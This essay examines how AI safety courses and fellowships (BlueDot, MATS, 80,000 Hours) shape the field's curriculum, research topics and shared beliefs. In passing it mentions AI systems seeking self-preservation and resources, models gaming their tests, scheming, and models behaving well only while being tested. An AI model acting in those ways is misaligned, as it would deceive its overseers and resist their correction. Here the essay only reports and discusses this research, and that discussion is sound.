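Before 2020, someone who finished a long podcast interview about AI risk and wanted to learn more had little help deciding what to read next. One of BlueDot Impact's founders recalled in *How educational courses help build fields* that the usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, where researchers post their work, or to talk to researchers. The forum mixed important papers with half-baked ideas, and talking to researchers favored people confident enough to ask experts basic questions.

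BlueDot calls its free courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field". If that is roughly true, the few people who choose the readings strongly influence what newcomers think the field is about.

### The older reading

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both in the top group of influences in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, wrote much of what early recruits read. Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve AI could set off an intelligence explosion, in which progress suddenly becomes very fast. If both are right, a mistake in an AI's goals could be disastrous and people might have little time to correct it.

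Both arguments were required reading in the undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from an early Cambridge syllabus. Most of the skeptical readings were optional, including a summary of Eric Drexler's alternative to the single superintelligent agent and an essay arguing that coherent behavior doesn't imply having goals. However, an essay on whether humans will build goal-directed agents at all was required. Students could also do an optional exercise on how the prediction that AGI will transform the world might turn out to be false.

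### Who wrote the first curriculum

The Cambridge syllabus grew out of a reading group on technical safety papers. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and didn't come back, while experienced members kept explaining the same ideas. Dewi Erwan, who later co-founded BlueDot, started work on an introductory course with Richard Ngo. The course moved online because of the pandemic, and 230 people applied to the second round.

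Ngo was not working for an AI company when he wrote the first version of the syllabus, but he was while he revised it. He had been a research engineer at DeepMind before becoming a PhD student at Cambridge, where he was studying how far the development of AI resembles the evolution of human intelligence when he wrote that version. According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked there on AI governance until he resigned in November 2024. Filan (2022) introduced him in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* as an OpenAI researcher who had designed the course, and the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* shows that he was still maintaining the syllabus later that year.

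Research from OpenAI, Ngo's employer, was prominent in the course. *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021), the version published for the next round, included two weeks on training AI with human feedback and breaking up tasks so that people can check them. Five of the seven readings named for those weeks described work done wholly or partly at OpenAI. This may only show that OpenAI had published much of the important work on these methods. Ngo also told students that none of the techniques for learning from humans solved the whole alignment problem.

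### From 2021 to 2026

The 2021 course lasted eight weeks plus a project. Groups of four to six people met with a facilitator for an hour and a half each week. BlueDot's current equivalent, *Technical AI Safety*, takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks.

| Week or unit | Late 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What AGI is and when it might arrive | Why building AI safely is hard |
| 2 | How AI might come to have the wrong goals | Training safer models |
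| 3 | How this could cause a catastrophe | Testing models for danger, including one company's methods |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Interpretability |
| 5 | Breaking up tasks so that people can check them | Defenses that assume a model may cause harm |
| 6 | Interpretability and mathematical theories of agents | Career plans and applications |
| 7 | AI governance | None |
| 8 | Project | Separate project course |

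The table leaves out the introduction to machine learning that Ngo offered beforehand. It also makes BlueDot look as if it has dropped more of the general arguments and governance than it has, because BlueDot now recommends taking another course, AGI Strategy, first.

The early course spent two of its first three weeks on how an AI's goals could go wrong and what might follow. Students learned to distinguish outer alignment from inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying a reward that captures what people want. Dario Amodei's boat, which circled a lagoon collecting points, is an example of failing at this. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the AI to adopt the intended goal even when the reward is right. For instance, a program trained in mazes where the exit is always green might learn to look for green things.

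Paul Christiano was the lead or only author of four of the 27 core readings listed for the first seven weeks, and Evan Hubinger, who developed the idea of inner alignment, was the lead or only author of three. Bostrom had two and Yudkowsky none. No reading came from AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased decisions about loans, jobs or policing.

By 2026 the evidence in the readings had become more concrete. The required readings in BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* include one on recent models that exploit flaws in their tests and another on risks from many AI systems interacting. Christiano's "What failure looks like", a core reading in 2021, is now optional. The readings on debate, a method in which AIs argue and a person judges, are also optional in BlueDot's *Training safer models*. That unit covers both human feedback and its limits.

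BlueDot dropped agent foundations, the attempt to describe AI agents with rigorous mathematics, from the course. A commenter on the founder's history of the course thought this reasonable, partly because the research is less pressing if AGI will arrive sooner. Whether or not that was BlueDot's reason, it shows how a forecast can determine which research newcomers hear about. If the forecast is wrong, fewer people will know the slower approach.

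The companies' own research remains prominent. Students can choose which company's safety testing to study from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. One participant's summary of the 2025 version, also called *Technical AI Safety*, mentions Anthropic's work on poisoned training data, its responsible scaling policy, and the outside evaluator METR.

### What the courses take for granted

The 2021 course presented the timing of AGI as uncertain. Students read a summary of a forecast that there would probably be enough computing power within four decades to train networks as large as human brains to do highly impactful tasks. Ngo described the estimate as highly uncertain. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the course most people now start with, opens with a unit called "The Race to AGI". Rapid progress since 2021 has made this premise much easier to defend, but the opening still has students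 start by thinking about how to respond to AGI.

In 2021, a former participant objected to another premise, writing that all the required readings on goals essentially took it for granted that AGI would have large-scale goals. This person had never considered that AGI might lack such goals before taking the first round. Ngo agreed that students should consider the question and swapped in a reading by Joe Carlsmith. This was a good response, but it depended on a participant remembering an essay that Ngo had since made optional.

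Misaligned AI is less dominant now. AGI Strategy covers loss of control alongside authoritarianism and biological misuse. In an earlier 2026 outline from BlueDot Impact, students chose among power concentration, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. BlueDot has changed its list of threats quickly, but every threat listed has been a large-scale danger from advanced AI. Neither outline has a unit on discrimination.

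The 2021 course treated technical research as the main remedy and spent one week on governance, although the organizers also released a separate governance curriculum. AGI Strategy now has lessons on slowing development and on objections to the course's own arguments. An earlier opening unit, BlueDot Impact's *Racing to a Better Future*, included an essay titled "It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically". Yet frontier AI companies are the first destination BlueDot describes to people considering its technical course, ahead of fellowships and policy work. It also offers to introduce promising participants to hiring managers.

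*Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* presented a different way of introducing the subject. The course drew on general lessons from industries such as information security and defense, and taught hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system can cause harm. Students who start there are more likely than those who start with Bostrom to see AI as a new case of an old engineering problem rather than a problem without precedent.

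### How far the readings have spread

The online round before Ngo's 2021 post had about 150 participants. Its organizers founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022, and the organization reports 400 participants that year, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. By November 2026, more than 10,000 people had taken its courses. That total includes governance and biosecurity courses, so fewer have studied technical safety.

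Many others have read the same material without enrolling. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) passed Ngo's curriculum on to people running their own groups. MATS wrote a strategy reading list for its average scholar, "who should have completed the AISF Alignment Course" (BlueDot's course). A Toronto student group, TAISI, described its 2025 readings as almost a copy of BlueDot's. BlueDot Impact publishes guidelines for groups that want to run their own versions.

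Copies of a course can also keep teaching ideas after the original has moved on from them. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) still spends a week each on outer and inner alignment, much as Ngo's generation learned them.

The founder who wrote the course's history considers a common framework one of the course's main benefits, saying that a curriculum helps people "download your model" of a field and gets everyone "singing from the same hymn sheet". It also lets outsiders see what the field believes, so they can criticize it. The founder acknowledged an early objection that serious people could work through the original sources alone, and thought it plausible that those who did so were likely to become successful researchers. A course saves such people time, but they may do less of the independent thinking that made them good.

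### What became of the 2022 class

BlueDot Impact's most detailed published outcomes are for its 2022 alignment course. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports 450 applications, 342 offers and a cost of about £440 per student. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. By 2024 they counted 123 who did so more or less full time, or 36% (BlueDot gives 37%).

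Staff looked up each person's online profiles and sent alumni a survey in January 2024, but did not publish the survey's response rate. Looking everyone up avoids hearing only from satisfied graduates, but someone had to decide from a LinkedIn page or a blog whether a person's work was "AI safety-motivated".

Of the 105 additional people in the field, 85 already wanted to work on AI safety when they applied. BlueDot says it helped them find good jobs sooner. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plan. Staff believed "most of the 20" would not otherwise be in AI safety, but they counted all 20 in their conclusion.

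If the course brought all 20 into the field, it cost about £7,500 for each of them, which would be extremely cheap. They make up 16% of the alumni now working on AI safety, somewhat above the 10% that 80,000 Hours guessed for BlueDot's courses in general. But ChatGPT came out during the same period and interest in AI grew widely, so some of the 20 might have entered the field anyway. Comparing the alumni with the 108 applicants who got no offer, especially those who narrowly missed one, would have helped to isolate the course's effect, though even the near misses might differ from the people accepted.

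BlueDot knows much less about what the 2022 students did on the course. At the time, it had "no idea" whether people were doing the readings or who attended each session. The founder elsewhere put the average completion rate at about 75%, compared with as little as 20% for many online courses, but wrote in the comments that a similar figure had come from memory.

BlueDot now claims on its homepage that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course, but it doesn't give the sample or define an impactful role. Its *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* was more cautious and called the course's real effect very difficult to measure.

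### Ahmed's study of shared beliefs

The social scientist Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published the best-known outside account of this system in the journal First Monday in 2024. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to a talk announcement from Princeton CITP, the technology policy center where they worked, they examined four practices: community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

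The researchers claimed that these practices reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that AGI is close makes a career in safety seem urgent, and advisers then send people to forums where they read more forecasts. Some of those people go on to do research and write the papers that the next newcomers study. The researchers also argued that members who take jobs in industry, universities and policy carry the community's ideas with them.

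In a qualitative study, Ahmed and colleagues traced where the community's main ideas came from and analyzed how each practice develops and spreads them. They began with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and ends up building language models at a technology company. This path resembles several real careers, but the study didn't measure how many people follow it or how much their beliefs change along the way.

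The study also deliberately left parallel communities, including AI ethics, largely unexplored, which makes it hard to tell what is unusual about AI safety. Economists and climate scientists also have standard textbooks, conferences and ways of recruiting students. A shared framework isn't evidence that its contents are wrong. The study is more persuasive about how agreement spreads than about whether people would have reached the same views anyway.

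Critics of the field have used the account, as in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. The people it describes have shown less interest, at least on one of their own forums, where a link to the paper drew three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't find the main point, the person who posted the link replied that someone else had written the paper, and the third comment was about formatting. The BlueDot founder's history wasn't written as a response to the paper, but it is a more useful one because the founder accepts that courses create a shared framework and argues that a young field needs it.

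### Who writes papers with whom

If safety researchers and ethics researchers learn from different sources, they may also work with different people. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested this on papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

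The researchers scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. About 45% of papers scored 1 (pure safety), 46% scored 0 (pure ethics) and 9% scored in between (mixed). The researchers scored authors the same way and linked coauthors, keeping only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

The main measure was homophily, the share of links that join people in the same group. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher, and 68.2% for links involving an ethics researcher. Shuffling the labels or rewiring the network at random gave significantly lower figures.

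The 83.1% needs some care, because 51% of these repeat authors were mixed. The three percentages fit together exactly if there are only two groups. Suppose there are 100 links between safety researchers. A figure of 73.5% then implies 36 links across the divide, and 68.2% implies about 77 between ethics researchers, so

overall homophily = (100 + 77) ÷ (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%

Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each one to a side. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the two fields. But an author can count as mixed because of a single keyword, so probably fewer than 51% really work on both.

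The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% were on 88%. Randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels gave similar figures, 53% and 86%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from a few people in the network having a great many co-authors.

The share of pairs linked by a short chain of co-authors is a better sign of separation. In the study, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random. The gap is real but smaller than the headline figure suggests. The study excluded preprints and measured only co-authorship, so it would miss a safety researcher who reads ethics papers but writes only with other safety researchers.

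AI ethics and AI safety overlap in subject more than one might expect. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analyzed the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers more with anticipating risks from future AI capabilities. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Because the two sets of papers came from different conferences and laboratories, the study can identify shared topics but not how many people move between the fields.

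### Cause or reflection

Reading lists can't have created this division. The two main AI ethics conferences started in 2018, three years before Ngo's course went online, and safety research already had its own philosophers, funders and institutes. BlueDot trained only a few hundred people a year at first, and there is no reason to think many of them were ethics researchers.

The fields also had reasons to stay apart. Some ethics researchers think that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers find calls for justice too vague to build into a model. Safety researchers also developed much of their work outside universities, where they might have met colleagues with other interests. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that this freed them from academia's problems but perhaps also deprived them of some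 of its strengths.

A reading list can still maintain a division. A student who spends eight weeks on alignment without reading one paper about discrimination learns which researchers to cite and email, and may conclude that those who study discrimination work on something else. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety. They argue that this conflicts with how the field's researchers and organizations tend to think and talk. Newcomers who learn the narrower meaning from their first course have little reason to question it.

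Roytburg and Miller combine all six years in their homophily figures, but they published their data, so someone could check whether separation increased as the courses grew. An increase could still have other causes, such as the influx of new researchers after ChatGPT. A more informative test would compare BlueDot's alumni with safety researchers who entered the field at the same time without taking a course, particularly if it covered what both groups read and cited as well as their co-authors.

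## Research fellowships and the rise of interpretability

BlueDot's technical course takes 30 hours, while a research fellowship such as MATS takes about three months, often with a longer extension. Many fellows leave with a paper, a reference and a specialty, so the people who choose the mentors have a lot of influence over which skills the next safety researchers will have.

MATS is the largest of these fellowships. It had 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025 (MATS, *Summer 2025*), and 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026 (MATS, *Summer 2026*). In August 2026, MATS reported that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, gives 446 alumni at the start of 2026, and 75% of that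 is about 335 people. 80,000 Hours puts the whole field at around 1,000, though the two organizations may not count the same jobs.

### From application to job

Applicants to the MATS cohort starting in January 2027 chose among seven tracks, or broad research areas, wrote short answers and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced in the empirical track, which covers hands-on experiments with AI models, took one or two tests of technical skill and research taste. Everyone who got through then applied to particular "streams", each made up of one mentor or several who share a research agenda. Mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, often after an interview or a work test, and MATS made offers by combining their rankings with the applicants' own.

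In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the program's selection data. Of these, 804 went on to apply to streams, 189 were ranked by at least one stream, and 126 (5.7%) received offers. In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications had risen about twentyfold in three years. Most of that rise probably came before mid-2024, because the cohort counts in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* then stayed between about 900 and 1,500 until the jump in summer 2026.

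The same analysis describes how MATS used language models to score applicants to the empirical track that summer. Research skills made up half of the total score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. If two applicants had identical scores on everything, the one with distant experience got a total 20% lower than the one with directly matching experience. The weighting makes sense for a mentor who has 12 weeks to finish a project, but it also favors people who have already started the kinds of research MATS offers.

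About three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to 12 months, according to MATS (2026). Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's work. The extension accounts for about 60% of the program's researcher-hours, so a mentor's influence often lasts much longer than one summer.

MATS's headline figure for alumni doesn't break them down by employer, and "working in AI safety" can mean several things. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covered a cohort of 36 people. Within five months of finishing, 61% were working on safety full time. Of the whole cohort, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were in PhD programs, and only 6% had jobs at technical safety organizations. As of December 2024, 17% had not found work.

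Many fellows would like to work at a frontier AI company. Before a career fair in early 2024, MATS asked fellows which organizations they most wanted to meet. Among the 23 who answered, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter named Akash suspected that most of these fellows would do more good at a government institute, an independent evaluator or a new organization. Neel Nanda, who mentors for MATS and works at Google DeepMind, thought the preferences were reasonable for safety jobs, because the companies had some of the best teams in the fellows' research areas. MATS reported that only 3.7% of the alumni it surveyed were working on AI capabilities.

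Several other fellowships do similar work. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the ten-week ERA fellowship in Cambridge, the five-month Astra fellowship in Berkeley, and LASR Labs in London, where small teams spend 13 weeks taking a project to publication. Larkin also repeats an estimate that selective full-time programs accept 3% to 10% of applicants, and that Anthropic's own fellowship accepts about 1.6%.

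### How the supply of mentors decides what fellows study

MATS picks its mentors first and then looks for fellows to suit them. In *MATS Mentor Selection*, Daniel Filan described the winter 2024–25 process as a "chain of trust" in which MATS chose advisors, the advisors rated prospective mentors, the mentors chose fellows, and the fellows often chose their specific projects.

That winter, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take 80. Twelve advisors from nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers rated the mentors. MATS generally accepted anyone who scored at least 7 out of 10, and added some who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. It then used the ratings to decide how many fellows each mentor would get.

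Advisors and mentors narrow the options a lot before a fellow chooses a project. In winter 2023–24, mentors most often shaped a project together with the fellow, though some assigned a topic or offered a list. In the largest stream of summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects at the start, and fellows could pitch their own ideas too. Fellows had about a week to try projects out before submitting their preferences, and the researcher who pitched a project became its main mentor.

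Suppose 1,000 equally able people apply to a fellowship, half to study AI governance and half to study interpretability. If the program has mentors for 40 interpretability fellows and 10 governance fellows, 80% of the cohort will study interpretability. Interpretability applicants will have an 8% chance of getting in, compared with 2% for governance applicants. Some people who hear about these odds will switch to interpretability before the next round, so the applicants' interests will move closer to the mentors'. A few years later, some fellows will become mentors themselves, as has already happened at MATS, where Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus are both alumni and mentors.

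Governance is one example of the mentor shortage. MATS approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested in mentoring. Before the summer 2024 program, it asked 25 and heard from seven more. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Vaughan, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2024) acknowledged that the program had concentrated on technical research to the exclusion of governance. In the comments, Akash argued that the fellows' interests resulted from whom MATS selected, and pointed out that two thirds of ERA's next fellows would work on governance. MATS replied that the shortage of mentors held it back. It thought other fellowships were already using most of the available governance researchers, and that some researchers might not want to associate with the Berkeley scene around LessWrong.

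Kidd gave a different reason in the 2026 interview, saying that governance researchers had tended to get relatively low ratings from the mentor selection committee, even though it includes people who work on governance. He thought governance research was harder to do well. Both explanations may be true, but MATS chose the people who gave the low ratings, whereas it can't control a shortage of willing mentors.

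Outsiders can't easily check that judgment. MATS at first kept its advisors anonymous so that they would be frank. A commenter on Filan's post objected that statistics about the advisors' fields and employers weren't enough for outsiders to audit the chain of trust, and MATS later published some of the names. The selectors also have constraints. In a reply to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, a representative of the program said its choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders".

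MATS itself has worried about this influence. Drew and colleagues wrote that supporting too many mentors who share one style of research might unintentionally steer the whole field, because MATS was then taking about 60 fellows and they estimated that there were about 500 technical safety researchers.

### The rise of interpretability

MATS decided it had too much mechanistic interpretability research. In a typical early project, researchers gave a small language model a simple task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a drink, and traced which parts of the network did each step.

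Nanda has probably taught more newcomers to do interpretability research than anyone else. In late 2023 he accepted 30 people into a five-week training phase for MATS. They watched him do research live, studied four well-known papers (three from Anthropic), and then spent two weeks on a research sprint in pairs. Ten went on to the main program, where they made up about a sixth of the fellows. By 2026 he had worked with about 60 MATS fellows, roughly one in ten of the program's alumni.

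Interpretability also suits beginners. Applicants to Nanda's stream spent about ten hours trying to make progress on a small open problem. That test is realistic only in a field where someone with a laptop and a downloaded model can find something interesting in that time. Designing a treaty on AI chips doesn't produce results so quickly.

The share of interpretability at MATS rose sharply and then fell.

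| Cohort | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | About 20% (mechanistic only) | About 33% | Not given | Final projects |
| Winter 2023–24 | 44% | 18% | 17% | Fellows' research |
| Summer 2024 (planned) | 35% | 17% | 27% | Fellows' research |
| Early 2026 | 26% | 27% | 18% | Probably mentors |

Evaluations test what models can do and how they behave. The evaluations figures for 2023 and 2024 include demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Oversight and control cover ways of supervising AI systems and limiting the damage if they misbehave. The summer 2023 figures come from *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, and the early 2026 figures come from Kidd's interview. The 44% includes some interpretability research that isn't mechanistic, so the rise in 2023 was probably less steep than it looks.

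The fall in interpretability's share is better evidence of the selectors' power, because the share would have stayed high if applicants' interests had determined it. In 2024 MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability was overrepresented and planned to cut it, although interpretability was still the most popular subject among both applicants and potential mentors. For the following winter, MATS again accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor, based on the advisors' ratings.

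### Why people took it up, and who objected

Some academics have a less flattering explanation for interpretability's popularity than its scientific promise. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe work on interpretability and come from natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle language. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quoted, they wrote: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Students arrived already wanting to work on mechanistic interpretability, and their demand for supervision pushed some academics to embrace it.

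At universities, demand from students changed what advisors did, the opposite of what happened at MATS. The two effects can reinforce each other. A fellowship makes a subject attractive to students, the students bring it to their universities, and advisors who take it up can train more students.

Researchers in natural language processing also complained that the newcomers rarely took part in the field's established conferences and therefore kept reinventing its methods. This complaint is fairly serious because a fellow who rediscovers a method spends several months on it and may miss the corrections that earlier researchers worked out.

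Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Anthropic's papers made up much of the beginners' reading, and MATS depends on grants. But MATS reduced interpretability's share of its research while Open Philanthropy was one of its main donors, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. The funders may have changed their minds, or may never have cared much about the exact mix.

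In late 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was in effect pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda had already played down the most ambitious hopes for the field.

Nanda still defends a more modest version. He calls the approach "pragmatic" in the description of his summer 2026 stream. Fellows start with a problem that needs solving before AGI arrives, check whether they can study it on today's models, and use whatever method works. That might mean examining a model's internals, or just reading its written reasoning and altering it to see what changes. One project he suggests is using interpretability to stop models from realizing that they are being tested. Examining the model's internals might be worth the trouble here because a model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over, so observing its behavior won't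 reveal the problem.

Others still seek a deeper understanding. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, took MATS fellows in summer 2026 to work on a systematic, mathematical way of explaining what neural networks do. Kidd also sees room for slow, ambitious projects. He argues that AI systems may soon be able to do decades of research in a short time, and that they will need well-developed directions to work on.

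Critics can reply that "pragmatic interpretability" includes so many methods that it is hard to say what would count as failure. A fellow who solves a problem by reading a model's written reasoning has advanced safety research but provided little evidence for the original program of reverse-engineering networks. On the other hand, a research group that drops a disappointing method is evidence against the criticism that the field can't do so.

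By 2026 interpretability was one of several large subjects at MATS. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, from the same unsigned set of analyses, grouped 34 empirical streams from that summer, with eight in interpretability, 11 in evaluations of dangerous capabilities and 13 in control and oversight. One stream was counted twice. Nanda's stream was not among the 34 because he selects fellows separately. About 600 people applied to at least one interpretability stream, compared with about 630 for control and 700 for evaluations. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* now lists interpretability under the empirical track, along with control, evaluations and several other subjects.

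### Measuring concentration

One measure of a cohort's variety is the effective number of tracks, which uses a formula that economists apply to market shares. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each track's share of fellows. Four equal tracks give 1 ÷ (4 × 0.25²) = 4. If one track has 97% of the fellows and the other three have 1% each, the result is only about 1.1, because the three small tracks barely affect it.

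For early 2026, Kidd gave shares of 27% for evaluations, 26% for interpretability, 18% for oversight and control, 12% for "agency" (a mixed category that includes the mathematics of AI agents and AI sentience), 10% for governance and 9% for security. So

effective number of tracks = 1 ÷ (0.27² + 0.26² + 0.18² + 0.12² + 0.10² + 0.09²) = 1 ÷ 0.205 = 4.9

His rounded shares add up to 102%, and scaling them down to 100% raises the answer to 5.1. The program was about as varied as one with five equal tracks.

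The winter 2023–24 cohort was more concentrated. Its three largest tracks had 44%, 18% and 17% of the fellows, which leaves 21% for everything else. The effective number was between 3.3, if that 21% was a single track, and about 3.9, if it was many tiny ones. Variety seems to have increased since then, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the earlier shares count fellows, whereas Labenz had asked Kidd about mentors. In winter 2024–25, interpretability had a larger share of the fellows than of the mentors, and if that was still true in 2026, a count of fellows might give a number below five.

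The answer also depends on what counts as a separate track. MATS's empirical track now includes evaluations, interpretability, and oversight and control. Counting these as one track gives it 71% of Kidd's total and lowers the effective number of tracks to 1.9.

Whether the program is better described as five separate bets or two depends on what might go wrong. If interpretability fails, the people working on evaluations and control can continue, so five is the better description. But all three subjects rely mostly on experiments with current language models. If the lessons from those experiments don't apply to much more capable systems, all three could fail together, and two would be closer.

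### How much the field agrees

An intellectual monoculture could involve shared methods or shared beliefs, and a field can have one without the other. Shared methods are easier to notice because someone can count the papers or fellows using a given method, while people who share beliefs rarely need to state them. The main shared beliefs in AI safety are that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction and that this could happen fairly soon.

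Researchers warned in a 2025 paper, quoted by Transformer, of "groupthink" in research on scheming, which is when an AI system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. They compared this research with attempts around 50 years ago to teach language to apes, in which some scientists badly wanted to find language and read too much into the animals' signs. They argued that studies of scheming come mostly from a small, tight-knit set of overlapping authors who already expect AGI soon, and that people worried about rogue AI may see it too readily in ambiguous results.

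This warning about motives is reasonable, but a worried researcher can still run a good experiment. The overlap among authors is a bigger concern if the same people also review the work. Transformer described several habits that make this likely. Researchers often publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where new members must earn existing members' trust even if they work in the field professionally. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they don't publish at the usual machine learning conferences, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

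FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* is the best evidence on the other side. It reports on 17 long interviews with safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. Seven interviewees thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model with some additions, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or the gradual loss of human influence.

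They also disagreed about strategy. When the interviewer asked what mistakes the field had made, some said it had encouraged a race by supporting the leading AI companies, and others said its calls for a pause had been unhelpful. Several common complaints matched Transformer's, including insularity and too little independent thought.

These counts are a flawed measure of disagreement. The interviewer chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which would exaggerate how much the field disagrees. Not every topic came up in every interview, so people who didn't mention a view didn't necessarily reject it. The sample also left out people at both ends of the range of opinion. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the most pessimistic organizations, was available, and everyone interviewed at least partly accepted that AI could be an existential risk.

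So the interviewees disagree about how AI will develop and what to do about it, but they share the premise that it might be catastrophic. The interviews can't test that premise, because accepting it was in effect a condition of taking part. The interviewees were also less independent of one another than their disagreements might suggest. At least six, including Krueger, Filan and Richard Ngo, who wrote the first alignment curriculum, have mentored, spoken or worked at MATS.

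MATS also selects for people who accept this premise. It told applicants for winter 2023–24 that its ideal candidate would want a career in AI safety in order to reduce catastrophic risk, and mentors later rated their fellows' commitment to that goal at a median of 8 out of 10. A cancer institute also prefers to hire people who care about curing cancer, but nobody doubts that cancer exists. The size and timing of the danger from AI are still in dispute, and a researcher who thinks the field is wrong about them has little reason to apply.

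The interpretability case suggests that the field is fairly good at criticizing its methods. Hendrycks, Nanda, MATS and Google DeepMind are all part of the field, and each turned against some part of a popular research agenda within a few years. Comparable cases of insiders turning against one of the field's premises are harder to find. That could be because the premises are right, or because people who stop believing them leave. AI's rapid progress does support the premise about timing.

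Labenz asked Kidd in early 2026 whether somebody who didn't expect AGI until 2063 would be alone at MATS. Kidd said there was plenty of room for research that might take that long, mainly because AI systems might soon be able to do it much faster.

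## The 2025 decision to concentrate on AGI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. A career adviser finds it harder than MATS does to hedge on when AGI will arrive. MATS can take on a researcher who doesn't expect AGI until 2063 alongside others who expect it by 2030, but when a career adviser spends a month writing about nuclear weapons, it has less time for AI.

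### What 80,000 Hours announced

80,000 Hours made the decision because it thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that people could still influence the outcome, because laws and norms for AGI did not yet exist, and that it was well placed to help more people do so in time. It admitted that AGI by 2030 was far from guaranteed and called the new strategy a bet that might fail.

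80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, so the announcement mostly meant cutting back on other work. Staff would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and less to build up effective altruism. Old articles would stay online but might get less promotion. Staff would judge new work by how much it helped AI go better, which left room for subjects such as engineered pandemics that AI could make worse. In September 2026, the menu on the organization's page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its seven "core problems".

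The website and podcast had to cut back most on other subjects, because an article or episode about them takes time away from AI. Advisers had already been favoring people interested in AI, and 80,000 Hours could keep listing other jobs on its job board with little effort, though it would be more selective about them. According to its September 2025 review, the organization then published articles on AI-enabled power grabs, misuse of AI and the gradual loss of human influence. Its advisers accepted fewer applicants, which cut the number of calls by about 20%, and began approaching talented people who hadn't applied.

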